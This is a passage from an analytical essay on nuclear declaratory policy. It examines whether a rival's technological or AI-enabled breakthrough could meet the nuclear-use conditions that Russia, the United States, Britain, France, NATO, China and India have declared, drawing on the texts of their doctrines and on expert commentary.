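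Russia says that nuclear deterrence is intended to "neutralize" these risks. The neighbouring paragraphs show that neutralising a rival's weapon means making the rival afraid to use it, not destroying it. Under paragraph 12, deterrence aims to make a potential adversary realise that retaliation for aggression is inevitable. Under paragraph 14, Russia practises deterrence continuously, in peace and in war, "up to the beginning of nuclear weapons employment", so deterrence in this sense does not include nuclear use. *The Military Doctrine of the Russian Federation* (2014), a broader statement of defence policy by the Russian government, also refers to neutralising risks and threats, by "political, diplomatic and other non-military" means.

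In paragraph 18, Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons in response to the use of nuclear or other weapons of mass destruction, or to conventional aggression against Russia or Belarus that creates a "critical threat" to their sovereignty or territorial integrity. Paragraph 19 lists five conditions for nuclear use.

| Condition | What must have happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 19(a) | Ballistic missiles are attacking Russian or allied territory, and Russia has reliable data on the launch | Warning condition |
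| 19(b) | An adversary has used weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces or facilities abroad | Attack condition |
| 19(c) | An adversary has taken action affecting critical facilities whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response | Attack condition, loosely worded |
| 19(d) | An aggressor has used conventional weapons against Russia or Belarus, creating a critical threat to sovereignty or territorial integrity | Attack condition, narrowed by threat words |
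| 19(e) | Aircraft, missiles or drones have taken off en masse and crossed Russia's border, and Russia has reliable data on this | Warning condition |

None of the five conditions for nuclear use can be met by a threat alone, and paragraph 15 is a statement about the balance of power. The two warning conditions both require a launch, and 19(e) also requires the weapons to have crossed the border. A Russian president who was certain that a rival would fire tomorrow could not invoke either condition today. They allow launch on warning, which means firing while the enemy's weapons are on their way, but not pre-emptive use.

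### What "aggression" covers

The "critical threat" in paragraphs 18 and 19(d) limits which aggression counts and is not a separate ground for nuclear use. The Foreign Ministry's English is slightly ambiguous about what "which creates a critical threat" refers to, but the Russian is clear. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute's *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), an informal translation from the US Naval War College, prints the Russian alongside the English. The participle for "creating" is feminine and agrees with *agressiya* ("aggression"), while the words for "weapons" and "employment" are neuter, so the aggression itself must create the threat. The 2020 edition of the policy had the same structure but referred to the "very existence of the state" instead of sovereignty and territorial integrity.

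Putin's own summaries vary in how carefully they tie the threat to the use of weapons. When he previewed the change in September 2024, he referred to "when the enemy, using conventional weapons, creates a critical threat to our sovereignty", as quoted by Liang and Mutalov (2024) in *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*. Three months later he told reporters that Russia reserves the right to use nuclear weapons against certain non-nuclear states if they "pose a threat to us". That phrase doesn't mention weapons, but the sentence before it, included in Meduza's *Putin says he doesn’t know if the West understands Russia’s modified doctrine* (2024), makes clear that he meant states that join a nuclear power in aggression against Russia.

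The Fundamentals do not define aggression, but their legal basis includes the generally recognised norms of international law, so the UN General Assembly's *Definition of Aggression*, annexed to Resolution 3314 of 1974, is a sensible place to look for a definition. Article 1 defines aggression as "the use of armed force by a State" against another state's sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence, or in any other way inconsistent with the UN Charter. The examples in Article 3 include invasion, bombardment, blockade, an attack on another state's forces and the sending of armed bands. They do not include building a weapon, and none of them closely resembles it.

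A Russian lawyer who wanted a wider meaning of aggression would probably start from Article 4, which says the list of acts is not exhaustive. But that article lets the Security Council, not the state that feels threatened, add other acts. According to *Definition of Aggression*, in the UN's legal library, the council has rarely if ever used the definition to decide whether aggression has occurred. Article 2 could also work against Russia, because it treats the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter as *prima facie* evidence of aggression. If Russia struck a rival's data centres before any attack, the evidence would point to Russia as the aggressor.

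The resolution does not control how Moscow uses the word, but Russia's own texts suggest a similar meaning. Paragraph 9 of the Fundamentals distinguishes "preparing" aggression from "committing" it. Paragraph 11 describes aggression by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a "joint attack". In the 2014 doctrine, Russia promises to treat an armed attack on Belarus, or any action "involving the use of military force" against it, as aggression. Even a looser meaning would do little to bring a breakthrough without an attack under 19(d), which separately requires the aggressor to use conventional weapons.

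The 2014 doctrine also defines two stages before aggression. A *military risk* is a situation that can lead to a military threat under certain conditions. (The Russian word, *opasnost*, is closer to "danger", the Naval War College's translation.) A *military threat* exists when there is a real possibility of armed conflict and some state is highly ready to resort to force. The doctrine counts strategic missile defences and long-range precision weapons as risks, and a foreign state's mobilisation for war as a threat.

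A new capability does not by itself turn a military risk into a military threat, because Russia's definition of a threat also requires readiness to use force. If Belmark finished its tracking network but kept its missile crews on ordinary duty, the network would most naturally count as a military risk under Russia's definitions. If Belmark put the crews on full alert in a crisis, it would pose a military threat, but it still would not have committed aggression.

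### Whether a risk can grow into a condition

The best argument that a breakthrough alone could meet Russia's conditions for nuclear use combines several paragraphs. Paragraph 15 says that the risks can "evolve into military threats" as the strategic situation changes. Paragraph 16 lists adapting to risks and threats and keeping adversaries uncertain among the principles of deterrence, and paragraph 8 allows Russia to adjust the whole document. Paragraph 13 gives Russia a reason to use this flexibility, because it bases deterrence on forces that can inflict unacceptable damage "under any circumstances". If a rival became able to destroy those forces, Russia would lose that ability. On this argument, Russia can deter a rival from firing hypersonic missiles, but it cannot deter anyone with a force that the rival can destroy. If Russia waited for the launch that paragraph 19(a) requires, it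 might have no nuclear weapons left to use.

Most of this case fails on the first risk listed, a potential adversary's possession of nuclear weapons and the means to deliver them. The United States has had both since long before Russia wrote the Fundamentals. If possessing a listed capability were enough for nuclear use, Russia's threshold would have been met since the day Putin signed the document. Pyotr Topychkanov makes the same point about the whole list in comments by Krivolapov, Trenin and colleagues for the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank. He writes that the listed dangers "in themselves are not a reason to use nuclear weapons", and that some already describe the current situation. He thinks Russia may have listed them to signal which trends could lead to nuclear escalation.

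Even a risk that had fully evolved into a military threat would fall one stage short of the grounds for nuclear use. Paragraph 15 explains such military threats as "threats of aggression", and neither paragraph 18 nor paragraph 19 includes a threat of aggression among those grounds. A defender of the wider reading could fairly answer that a breakthrough would have evolved, while American warheads have merely continued to exist, but that difference is not enough to meet the conditions for use.

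Paragraph 16(c) applies the principle of uncertainty only to the "scale, time, and place" of possible nuclear use, and does not mention the grounds for it. Oleg Krivolapov finds some deliberate ambiguity in the conditions for use, since Russia's leaders will decide how large an air attack has to be before it is "massive". But he still reads the detailed list as a message that Moscow will not use nuclear weapons "except in response to the specified forms of aggression". The Russian text somewhat supports his reading. The Foreign Ministry's English translation refers to conditions that "enable" the possibility of use, but the original word is *opredelyayushchimi*, "determining", which sounds more like a complete list.

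Paragraph 8 is the most serious part of the argument, but it is better evidence of what Russia might declare next than of what it has already declared. If Russia had to adjust the Fundamentals to cover a breakthrough, the present wording does not cover it. Russia has made such a change before. The 2014 doctrine classed the disruption of Russia's nuclear forces and missile warning systems as a military threat but did not mention it in the paragraph on nuclear use. By 2020 the Fundamentals had made interference with facilities needed for a nuclear response a condition for use. A listed danger can therefore become a condition for nuclear use, but in this case that took a new text.

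Such a change need not take long. Liang and Mutalov report that the 2024 revision followed a year of analysis by a group drawn from several ministries, and Putin signed it eight weeks after announcing the main points. He could have acted faster, because paragraph 8 sets no procedure or notice period. Official statements had also given some warning of the revision. Simon Saradzhyan, comparing the 2020 and 2024 editions for Harvard's Belfer Center, counted at least 12 occasions since the 2022 invasion of Ukraine on which Putin or his top officials claimed that a threat to Russia's sovereignty could lead to nuclear use. The Fundamentals did not yet include that condition. If Russian leaders began to speak in the same way about a rival's AI, that would be a reason to expect another revision, even if the text still required an attack.

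### "Actions affecting" critical infrastructure

Condition 19(c) leaves the most room for argument. In the Foreign Ministry's English version, it covers "actions by an adversary affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" if disabling those elements would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The Naval War College translates the hostile act as "a strike", and Saradzhyan uses "attack". The difference matters because a strike normally involves a weapon and damage, while an action that affects something may involve neither.

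The Russian word is *vozdeystviye*, which means an action or effect on something. It does not specify a weapon or necessarily imply damage. The drafters use stronger words elsewhere, including *napadeniye* ("attack") for the joint attack in paragraph 11 and an explicit reference to destroying hazardous facilities in 15(h). "Affecting" is therefore closer to the original than "strike".

The mention of disablement describes the kind of facility that must be targeted, one whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response. The clause does not require that loss to occur, so an adversary could meet the condition by briefly jamming a command post that worked normally an hour later. The clause also lacks the limits found in its neighbours, such as reliable data, a massive attack or a critical threat to sovereignty.

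There is still a good case for reading the clause narrowly. It protects Russia's "response actions", and a response implies an attack that has happened or is under way. The other four conditions all involve weapons that an adversary has used or launched. PISM writes that Russian thinking about retaliation for missile launches has long concerned a major attack on the nuclear arsenal and the leadership, and it mentions a separate provision for that scenario, presumably 19(c). On this reading, a few minutes of jamming in peacetime would not meet the condition. The text supports both readings, but the broader one is closer to the literal wording.

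Even the looser reading of 19(c) requires an action that reaches a Russian facility, so a capability breakthrough does not fit it. A rival that has trained an AI system to break into command networks, but has not yet used it, has not affected anything in Russia. A satellite that tracks a mobile launcher does not alter the launcher. An actual intrusion into a command network is a much closer case, because the intruder has at least reached the facility.

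### Pre-emption in Russian official statements

Putin discussed nearly the same danger on 7 December 2022. The Business Standard's *Putin says nuclear tensions 'rising' but Moscow won't deploy first* reports that he told his human rights council, "When we are struck, we strike back." But he declined to rule out first use, arguing that a state that would never use nuclear weapons first might be unable to use them second either, because a nuclear strike on its territory would leave it few options.

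Two days later, in Bishkek, a reporter asked him to explain. According to TASS's *Russia may borrow US idea of disarming strike*, he answered that the United States had a theory of pre-emptive strike and was developing a "disarming strike system". He described this as a way of attacking command centres with "modern high-tech means" to incapacitate them, which is closer to a decapitation option than a disarming one. He said that perhaps Russia should borrow its American partners' ideas, then added, "We're just thinking about it."

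These remarks show that a leading nuclear power takes such a capability seriously before anyone has used it, but they do not lower Russia's threshold. In the same answer, Putin contrasted American strategy with Russia's own, which "formulates a response to an attack", and said Russia would fire hundreds of missiles once its warning system detected a launch. He treated the American capability as a reason to consider changing Russian policy, which he would hardly have needed to do if the policy already allowed pre-emption. Western officials and analysts mostly saw the remarks as intimidation. A US official said in an Associated Press story carried by The Independent that President Biden's advisers viewed them as "saber-rattling". Arab News' *Putin says Russia could adopt US preemptive strike concept* quotes John Erath of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, who thought Putin wanted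 people in the West to believe that a longer war in Ukraine would increase the nuclear danger.

When Russia revised the Fundamentals in 2024, it added no clause on pre-emption. Similarly, in 2014 a senior general's remarks had led some observers to expect the new Military Doctrine to provide for preventive nuclear strikes, but the Carnegie Endowment's *2014* (2014) recorded that the published text contained no such provision. One change in 2024 was more permissive. The 2020 edition called nuclear weapons "exclusively" a means of deterrence, and Saradzhyan, crediting the Kommersant journalist Elena Chernenko, notes that the new edition drops the word. Russia still describes nuclear use as an "extreme and compelled measure", which Topychkanov finds reassuring when people in Russia and abroad are arguing for nuclear use on the battlefield or "for precautionary purposes".

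Some Western specialists doubt that the wording matters much. In reactions that the Belfer Center collected, William Alberque, a former arms control director at the International Institute for Strategic Studies, concluded that Russia will use nuclear weapons "whenever the President decides to do so". Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists suggested that Russia might as well have published a single page saying that. Both may be right about how Putin would behave, but neither identifies a declared condition that a breakthrough would meet.

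In November 2026, Dmitry Medvedev, deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, made the most direct official challenge to a narrow reading. He argued in the *Moscow Journal of International Law* that the Fundamentals permit a preventive nuclear strike. According to *Προειδοποίηση Μεντβέντεφ* (2026), a report in the Greek newspaper Ta Nea, he said they permit it when the state's very existence is in danger or when Russia suffers unacceptable damage. (The Greek word for the strike can mean either "preventive" or "pre-emptive".) If danger to the state's existence were enough on its own, a disarming option might well meet that condition.

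Medvedev's formula does not match the document he was interpreting. The reference to the state's existence comes from older editions, which allowed a nuclear response to conventional aggression only when that existence was threatened. "Unacceptable damage" appears in the current text only as something Russia must be able to inflict on others. His main example, as Ta Nea reports it, was the massive use of non-nuclear air and space weapons. A nuclear response to that would be first use but not preventive use, because the attack would already have begun. However, he seems to have offered this as one example among others, and he is a senior official writing in a law journal, so his article is good evidence that some people in Moscow want a broader reading. But under paragraph 20 the president decides whether to use nuclear weapons, and Medvedev's article does not amend the president's decree.

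Russia appears not to have amended its decree of November 2024. In *Россия расширила условия ядерной доктрины, почему это не привело к применению оружия*, the Russian journalist Savenko (2026) still treated it as the text in force in early December 2026. More changes are possible. In *Rysk kärnvapendoktrin vid ett vägskäl*, Delaryd (2026) writes that a report from FOI, Sweden's defence research agency, finds that Russia may need to rethink its nuclear strategy.

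Russia has made one relevant official statement on AI, in its national report for the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Kommersant's *МИД* quotes the Foreign Ministry as promising that human judgement and strict control by the top leadership will remain an "immutable constant" in nuclear matters as technology advances. The promise concerns control of Russia's own weapons and does not address how Russia would respond to a rival's AI.

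## Extreme circumstances and vital interests in American, British, French and NATO policy

Russia lists its conditions for nuclear use, while the United States, Britain and France each declare theirs in little more than a sentence. All three Western states use the phrase "extreme circumstances". Britain and France add "of self-defence", following the International Court of Justice's 1996 wording. The United States instead refers to defending "vital interests" and does not mention self-defence. An American president therefore has more room than a British or French leader to claim that a rival's capability breakthrough meets the declared threshold, though the claim would still go beyond what the text plainly covers.

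### Which American text is in force

According to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), the Pentagon completed its last formal Nuclear Posture Review in late 2022, under President Biden. The Trump administration has chosen not to write another. On 3 March 2026 Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary of defense for policy, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that he did not expect a formal review. He also called the first Trump term's declaratory policy, which dates from 2018, "very good", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026).

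Two weeks later another Pentagon official, Robert Kadlec, told a House subcommittee that the department was conducting a "nuclear strategy review" instead. Liang (2026) reports in *Pentagon Review to Assess Strategic Numbers* that the review would assess how many strategic weapons the United States needs against Russia and China together, and whether it needs more shorter-range ones. In August Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, the head of Strategic Command, previewed the results at a conference near Omaha. Both confirmed that declaratory policy would not change (Liang, 2026, *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*).

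Colby also said that the Pentagon would not release the review publicly, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026). It appears not to have come out since. In a letter of 24 November, Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley were still requesting a classified briefing on it, as well as written answers by 15 December (Defense Daily's *Markey, Merkley press Hegseth on administration's tactical nuclear plans*). The review will feed into the president's classified employment guidance. By law the executive must send Congress a summary of any changes to that guidance 60 days before they take effect, so some legislators could learn of a new rule that the public never sees.

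Officials' public remarks mostly concern regional wars and tactical weapons, and give little reason to expect a rule about breakthroughs. Colby reportedly also wants to put less weight on "damage limitation", which the Arms Control Association describes as a requirement to have enough weapons to destroy most or all of an adversary's nuclear forces before they can launch. This requirement defines what the force must be able to do, but not when a president would use it. Colby said of the United States and China that "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". An official who believes this has no obvious reason to write guidance for a rival gaining the ability to destroy US nuclear forces in a first strike.

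When officials called the policy "unchanged," they may have meant the text of the 2022 review, which is the latest formal statement, or that of the 2018 review, which Colby praised. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies prints a summary of the 2018 policy, not the 2022 one, in its 2026 compilation. The choice hardly matters for the main clause, which differs by only a few words between the two versions, but it matters more for the surrounding sentences, which are broader in the 2018 text.

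### The formulas of 2018 and 2022

The U.S. Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review* (2018) states that the United States "would only consider the employment of nuclear weapons in extreme circumstances", and only "to defend the vital interests" of itself, its allies and partners. It adds, "Extreme circumstances could include significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Its examples are attacks on civilians or infrastructure, on American or allied nuclear forces, on their command and control, and on the systems that detect and assess an attack.

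The main clause does not require an attack, but every example is one. Two phrases leave the list open. "Include, but are not limited to" allows only for other attacks, while "could include" is broader because it makes strategic attacks one kind of extreme circumstance without ruling out others. A breakthrough that a rival has not used would have to qualify as one of those other circumstances.

In the U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the Biden administration kept the main clause but rewrote most of the surrounding text.

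| Subject | 2018 | 2022 | Kind of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main clause | Nuclear use only in extreme circumstances, to defend vital interests | The same, with trivial changes | Threat condition |
| Non-nuclear attacks | "Could include" significant strategic attacks, with examples | A "narrow range" of attacks with strategic effect, without examples | Attack condition |
| War with two nuclear powers | Not among the examples | "Would constitute an extreme circumstance" | Attack condition, since fighting has begun |
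| Rivals' new capabilities | Breakthroughs could change American forces, policy and posture | Advances could create "unpredictable pathways" for escalation | Balance-of-power statement |

The 2022 review deliberately gives no examples of the narrow range. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy* quotes a Pentagon official as saying that the range is "very narrow" and that the review neither defines nor illustrates it. This leaves less evidence of what the drafters had in mind, but they did tie the range to "deterring attacks". They said they had rejected a no-first-use pledge because competitors were developing non-nuclear capabilities "that could inflict strategic-level damage" on the United States and its allies. In this argument, a rival's capability is the reason for keeping the option of first use, which would be considered if the rival attacked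 with that capability.

The sentence on two wars better supports a broad reading. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review said only that certain attacks "could" be extreme circumstances, whereas its successor said that a near-simultaneous conflict with two nuclear powers would be one. Such a conflict is a strategic situation rather than a particular attack on the United States. If a situation can qualify, one could argue that the approaching loss of the American deterrent should too. But in the successor's example, the United States would already be at war.

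### How far the American wording stretches

An American president could apply the main clause to a breakthrough without amending it. The president would need to decide that vital interests were in danger and that the circumstances were extreme, and neither formula defines those terms. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review adds that the United States would "retain some ambiguity" about the precise circumstances. A Russian president would need a new decree to do the same, because each Russian condition refers to a launch, a use of weapons or an action affecting a Russian facility.

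The 2018 wording shows how such a reinterpretation might happen. President Obama's 2010 review also limited nuclear use to extreme circumstances but did not mention significant non-nuclear strategic attacks. When the Trump administration added them, a speaker at a Pentagon briefing said the new wording "clarifies long-standing policy". General Paul Selva, then vice-chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the language was exactly that of 2010 with one sentence added. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works to reduce nuclear dangers, replies that there were two new sentences and that they dramatically changed what counts as "extreme". If Selva was right, the older wording already covered these attacks without naming them. A later administration could likewise claim that the current wording already covers a disarming option, and an outsider would struggle to disprove this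 from the main clause alone.

The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review discusses breakthroughs separately from its threshold for nuclear use. A passage on technological uncertainty covers discoveries that would make American nuclear forces, or their command and control, "highly vulnerable to attack", which is very close to a disarming or decapitation option. It says such breakthroughs would "dramatically affect U.S. nuclear force requirements, policy, and posture". Seven pages later, the declaratory policy names attacks on the same forces and command systems as possible grounds for nuclear use. The review evidently distinguishes being vulnerable to an attack from suffering one, and includes only the attack in its threshold.

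The claim that a breakthrough would affect "policy" does not show that the existing American declaration covers a breakthrough. A defender of the broad reading could fairly take "policy" to include declaratory policy, but the claim would then suggest that a breakthrough would lead the United States to declare something new, as Russia could by adjusting its decree.

The 2018 review also gave nuclear weapons the role of a "hedge against an uncertain future". As the Pentagon described it, hedging means being able to modify the nuclear force quickly, so that adversaries have less hope of gaining an advantage through a "break out". Hedging is therefore a way to answer a rival's breakthrough with more or different weapons, rather than a threshold for using them. The Biden administration dropped hedging from the stated roles in 2022 but still promised to manage the same risks.

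Other phrases favour the narrow reading without settling the matter. The 2018 text is ambiguous about what might lead to a nuclear "response", a word that normally implies an earlier act by someone else. The Pentagon also stated there that every president since 1945 had considered nuclear use only "for defensive purposes", but a president planning a preventive strike would surely call it defensive, so that phrase does little to rule one out. Stronger evidence is that supporters of the ambiguity explain its value in terms of attacks. Kroenig and Rosenstein, in *Nuclear priorities for the Trump administration*, recommend keeping the first-use option so that an adversary must fear nuclear escalation "even in response to a non-nuclear, strategic attack".

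In the 2018 policy, American officials also committed to following the law of armed conflict in "the initiation and conduct of nuclear operations" if deterrence failed. The 2022 review added that lawyers check nuclear plans for compliance with that law and that the United States will not intentionally target civilians in violation of it.

These commitments restrict a preventive strike less than they seem to. The law of armed conflict mainly governs how states fight, including which targets they may hit and how much harm to civilians they may accept. The UN Charter and the law of self-defence mainly govern whether a state may start fighting. A strike on remote missile silos might therefore satisfy the Pentagon's rules on targets and still be an unlawful preventive attack. A strike on a data centre beside a city would be much harder to defend even under those rules. The words "if deterrence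 fails" may be a more useful limit, because deterrence of attack has not failed while the rival has attacked nobody.

A breakthrough without an attack therefore fits the American formula only if the reader treats an unused capability as something vital interests already need defending against, and disregards both the examples and the passage on breakthroughs. The American wording is still easier to stretch than the Russian, which does not cover a breakthrough at all. The Russian wording fits better if a rival has tampered with a command network without damaging it, because its clause on "actions" affecting critical facilities covers this almost literally, while the American example requires an "attack" on command and control.

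### French vital interests

France states its current policy in the National Strategic Review of July 2025. Under paragraph 170, nuclear use is conceivable "only in extreme circumstances of self-defence", and not for "conquest, aggression, coercion or consolidation of a military advantage". Under paragraph 167, the purpose of deterrence is to protect France from nuclear or non-nuclear aggression by a state against its vital interests. Here "vital interests" limits which aggression matters, much as "critical threat" does in Russia's policy, so France has stated an attack condition.

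French policy excludes nuclear use for "consolidation of a military advantage", so a leading power could not cite it as a model for striking a rival that was about to catch up. The phrase would less clearly restrain a French president whose own deterrent was about to become useless. France has no overall military advantage over the United States, Russia or China to consolidate, and the president would be trying to avoid subjection. The requirement of self-defence would rule out such a strike unless the president adopted the view that a state may defend itself against a capability even when no one has used it or is about to, and few lawyers accept that view.

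French policy on the "nuclear warning" also assumes that an attack has happened. If a state misjudged France's vital interests and attacked it, France might carry out this single strike to make that state abandon its "ongoing acts of aggression". For the period before an attack, when vital interests "are likely to be threatened", the review mentions conventional military manoeuvres as part of deterrence. The review thus recognises a stage at which there is a threat but no attack, and the measures it describes for that stage are conventional.

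France carries its nuclear weapons on both submarines and aircraft. One reason, according to paragraph 179, is that having both protects the deterrent from "unexpected technological breakthroughs" that might help an enemy find submarines or shoot down aircraft and missiles. This is a balance-of-power statement, and its remedy is to keep two kinds of force. The remedy works well against a discovery in one field, since France would still have its aircraft if AI exposed its submarines. But a decisive AI advantage might improve both submarine detection and air defence at about the same time, and then the second force would offer much less protection. The paragraph offers no further remedy for that case and does not make the loss of both forces a ground for nuclear use.

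President Macron put more stress on uncertainty in his speech of 2 March 2026. He said that French deterrence is meant to stop any state "from encroaching on our vital interests", that France has deliberately never specified those interests, and that its red lines "are not clear. They cannot be." He suggested that these interests extend beyond France's borders, asking whether the survival of its closest partners could be at risk without affecting France's vital interests. "Encroaching" is a milder word than "attacking", so a rival that used an AI advantage to dictate French policy would arguably be encroaching on those interests even without attacking.

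Most of this uncertainty is about which interests France protects, while a breakthrough raises the question of what must happen to those interests before France could use nuclear weapons. Macron could count the survival of the nuclear force, or France's freedom to decide for itself, as a vital interest, and no other official could overrule him. Under the 2025 review, nuclear use would still require aggression against that interest. He also said in the speech that French doctrine would keep its "strictly defensive character", so one loose verb is weak evidence of a lower threshold. The French wording therefore does not cover a breakthrough that its owner has not used.

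In the same speech, Macron ordered an increase in the number of warheads to keep the arsenal able to inflict "assured destruction" in a more dangerous environment. He also plans to station parts of the nuclear air force temporarily in allied countries to make its aircraft harder for an adversary to target. Such measures also weaken the motive for preventive war.

### British self-defence

Britain's 2025 *Strategic Defence Review* sets out the country's current policy in a box headed "UK nuclear policy". Britain would consider using nuclear weapons "only in extreme circumstances of self-defence", which include defending its NATO allies. The policy does not mention an attack, and the box has no list of excluded purposes like the French one, so whether a rival's breakthrough could meet the threshold depends mostly on what "self-defence" means. On a strict reading of the UN Charter, self-defence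 requires that an attack has taken place. Many lawyers believe it also covers an attack that is about to happen, in which case warning of an attack could also meet the threshold.

A breakthrough without an attack would meet the British self-defence formula only if the prime minister treated a rival's ability to attack as if it were an imminent attack. The American formula requires a less strained reading, because "vital interests" may be in danger for years, whereas self-defence in its usual legal sense requires an attack that has started or is imminent.

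Two other statements in the review could mislead a reader about the threshold. The first is that Britain's nuclear weapons exist to "preserve peace, prevent coercion, and deter aggression". Britain hopes to prevent coercion by possessing the weapons, and has not declared that it would use them against a state that made demands. This holds even for a rival with a decisive AI advantage, which might coerce Britain through demands alone and so seem to fall within the weapons' stated purpose. The second is that a threat to the vital interests of Britain or France would also threaten those of the other. This expresses solidarity and permits neither country to do anything, though it sounds like a threat condition when read alone.

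The British government declines to say "precisely when, how, and at what scale" it would contemplate nuclear use, but it makes clear that any use would have to be in self-defence.

Britain would suffer more than France from a breakthrough in submarine detection, because it has no nuclear-armed aircraft of its own to fall back on. It maintains four submarines so that at least one is always at sea, explaining that the deterrent must not be "vulnerable to pre-emptive action". A rival that could follow the submarine on patrol would have most of what it needed to disarm Britain. A prime minister might reasonably call such circumstances extreme, perhaps well before a French president would. That would satisfy only half of the formula, because tracking the submarine would still not be an attack.

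### NATO and states without nuclear weapons

NATO's wording is broader than that of its European nuclear members. In its 2016 Warsaw summit communiqué, the alliance promised to impose unacceptable costs on an adversary if the "fundamental security" of any member came under threat. This condition does not require an attack, so a hostile state's ability to carry out a disarming strike would arguably meet it. The sentence does not specify that the costs would be nuclear, although it appears in a passage about nuclear deterrence. The 2022 Strategic Concept, NATO's main statement of strategy, repeats the promise of unacceptable costs and describes the circumstances in which NATO might have to use nuclear weapons as extremely remote.

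NATO could not act by itself on its language about threats to a member's fundamental security, because the weapons belong to its members, whose own leaders decide on their use. Britain assigns its weapons to the alliance's defence but keeps that decision for itself, and France takes no part in NATO's nuclear planning. If a breakthrough posed such a threat, each nuclear government would still have to consider its own declared threshold. Allies could cite NATO's broader phrase to argue that the situation was grave, but that would not meet the French requirement of an attack or the British requirement of self-defence.

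American and British assurances rule out using or threatening to use nuclear weapons against a state that has none, belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps its obligations. If such a state made the breakthrough, Washington or London would have to change its assurance before its "extreme circumstances" formula could apply. The 2018 American text and the current British one allow such a change in response to new technologies.

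## No first use in China and India, and earlier use in Pakistan and North Korea

China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, so it publishes no "extreme circumstances" clause like those of the United States, Britain and France. India makes a similar promise, with an exception for chemical and biological attacks. Pakistan and North Korea face enemies with stronger conventional forces and keep the option of first use. One clause in North Korean law comes closer than any other published threshold to explicitly covering a rival's breakthrough.

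### China's pledge

China's current declared policy is in the State Council Information Office's white paper of 27 November 2025, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) calls it the most definitive statement of Chinese nuclear policy in some 20 years. The white paper commits China to no first use "at any time and under any circumstances" and describes its wider defence policy as one of "striking only after being attacked".

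On their face, these words exclude nuclear use against any breakthrough. A rival that has gained a disarming option has not yet used a nuclear weapon, so a Chinese nuclear strike would be the first, however large the rival's lead and however certain Beijing is that the new system works. China also says that it has a "nuclear strategy of self-defense". Britain uses self-defence to state when it might use nuclear weapons, but the Chinese phrase cannot serve that purpose for first use, because China's pledge already rules out first use in every circumstance.

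China complains that "a certain country", evidently the United States, seeks "absolute strategic superiority". It adds that missile defences and military uses of space, cyberspace and AI are "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". This complaint is about the balance of power, and it mentions AI, which Russia's list of risks does not. In the same document, China repeats its no-first-use pledge and says that it keeps to it despite "growing strategic security threats".

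China says it is responding to those threats by improving early warning, command and control, missile penetration, rapid response and survivability. Each of these makes some part of a disarming attack harder. The white paper gives little other detail, and the Arms Control Association says it offers only a limited glimpse of the reasons for China's large nuclear build-up. Better missiles would also help a country that planned to strike first, so the improvements will not reassure a rival that distrusts the pledge.

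### Would the pledge hold?

Specialists have argued for years about whether China's no-first-use pledge would hold if a conventional attack destroyed Chinese nuclear weapons. As written, the pledge forbids a nuclear response because the attacker has not used a nuclear weapon. But if China kept to it, it might lose its deterrent.

Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel studied Chinese strategic writing and interviewed Chinese experts for a 2015 article in *International Security*, and found that China was allowing limited ambiguity over how the pledge would apply. The Pentagon goes further, judging in its annual reports on the Chinese military that China's strategy probably includes considering a nuclear strike in response to a non-nuclear attack that threatens the survival of its nuclear forces or their command. Yao Yunzhu, a Chinese major general, argued in 2013 that China would not change the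 policy, but acknowledged that American missile defences and conventional strike weapons had led some Chinese to question it.

The Pentagon's view is an American estimate of what Chinese leaders might do, and it too assumes an attack has occurred. If the estimate is right, China might use nuclear weapons in response to more kinds of attack than its published policy allows, but a breakthrough that a rival has not used would still not meet that unstated threshold.

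If Beijing would break its no-first-use pledge to save its deterrent from conventional missiles, it might also do so to save it from a rival's nearly complete tracking network. But missiles that are already destroying silos leave hours to respond, while an unfinished programme leaves time to build more launchers, which China says it is doing. China could also withdraw the pledge, a unilateral promise that no outsider can enforce. Withdrawal would weaken its claim to have the "most stable, consistent and predictable" policy of any nuclear-weapon state, because it presents the pledge as proof.

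The 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook from China's Academy of Military Science, treats launching on warning of a nuclear attack as consistent with no first use. In the scenario it describes, China fires after confirming that enemy nuclear missiles are on their way but before they land. The argument is that the enemy has already used nuclear weapons by launching them. China does not announce such a policy in the white paper, but it would need early warning and rapid response to carry one out.

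"Use" could arguably begin at launch or at detonation. In either case the enemy must have fired, so the argument for launch on warning does not justify striking a rival that has only become able to fire. The practical danger is that China could launch on a false alarm and so use nuclear weapons first while believing that it had kept its promise.

### India's exception

India's Cabinet Committee on Security, a small group of senior ministers, published the country's nuclear doctrine on 4 January 2003. Under it, India will use nuclear weapons only "in retaliation against a nuclear attack" on Indian territory or on Indian forces anywhere. India also retains the option of a nuclear response to a major biological or chemical attack on India or its forces.

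Both provisions require an attack. The exception makes India's pledge weaker than China's, but it does not cover a capability breakthrough. If a rival used AI to design a new pathogen, India could not invoke the exception until the rival had used the pathogen in a major attack. The exception also makes it harder to argue that the doctrine implies others, because the ministers considered which non-nuclear dangers might justify nuclear use and included only biological and chemical attacks.

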